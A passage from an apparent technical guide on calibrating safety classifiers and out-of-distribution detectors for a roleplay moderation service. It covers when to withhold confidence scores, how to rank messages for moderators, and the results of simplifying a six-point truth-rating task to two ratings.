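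Unfamiliar text is often harmless. The detector that used the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. After Feng and colleagues added 20 such conversations to its familiar examples, it flagged 7.6% and still caught as many unsafe conversations. A roleplay service could stop most false alarms about roleplay in the same way, but this would not make the calibrator more accurate on roleplay. The team should therefore label roleplay and check the calibrator on it before adding roleplay to the detector's familiar examples.

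### When to withhold the probability

The service has no basis for telling anyone that a reply has an 80% chance of being right if it has no recent labels for the current model and kind of text, or if the latest sample shows an error large enough to change decisions. Replacing the number with a phrase such as "very likely" doesn't help, because readers will take that as a probability too.

A ranking may still be useful. Moderators who have time for 100 messages a day can review the 100 with the highest scores without knowing the true probabilities. This requires a good AUROC on labelled target text, measured across all the characters in the queue, because a model that ranks messages well only within each character could still give the highest scores to harmless messages from villains.

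When even the ranking of answers by confidence is poor, the system should abstain or send the case to a person. Brom and Weigang found this problem on LIAR2, a dataset in which a model rates political claims on a six-point scale of truth. No confidence threshold gave 90% accuracy, and Jev was right on only 9 of its 20 most confident answers. Conformal sets contained the right rating about 90% of the time, but only by including about four of the six ratings on average.

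Asking a simpler question worked better. When Brom and Weigang reduced the six ratings to two, mostly true or mostly false, the models were right in 95% to 97% of their 100 most confident answers. Similarly, a roleplay service could ask whether a message needs a moderator's attention instead of which exact category of harm it falls into. The new question would need its own labels and calibrator.
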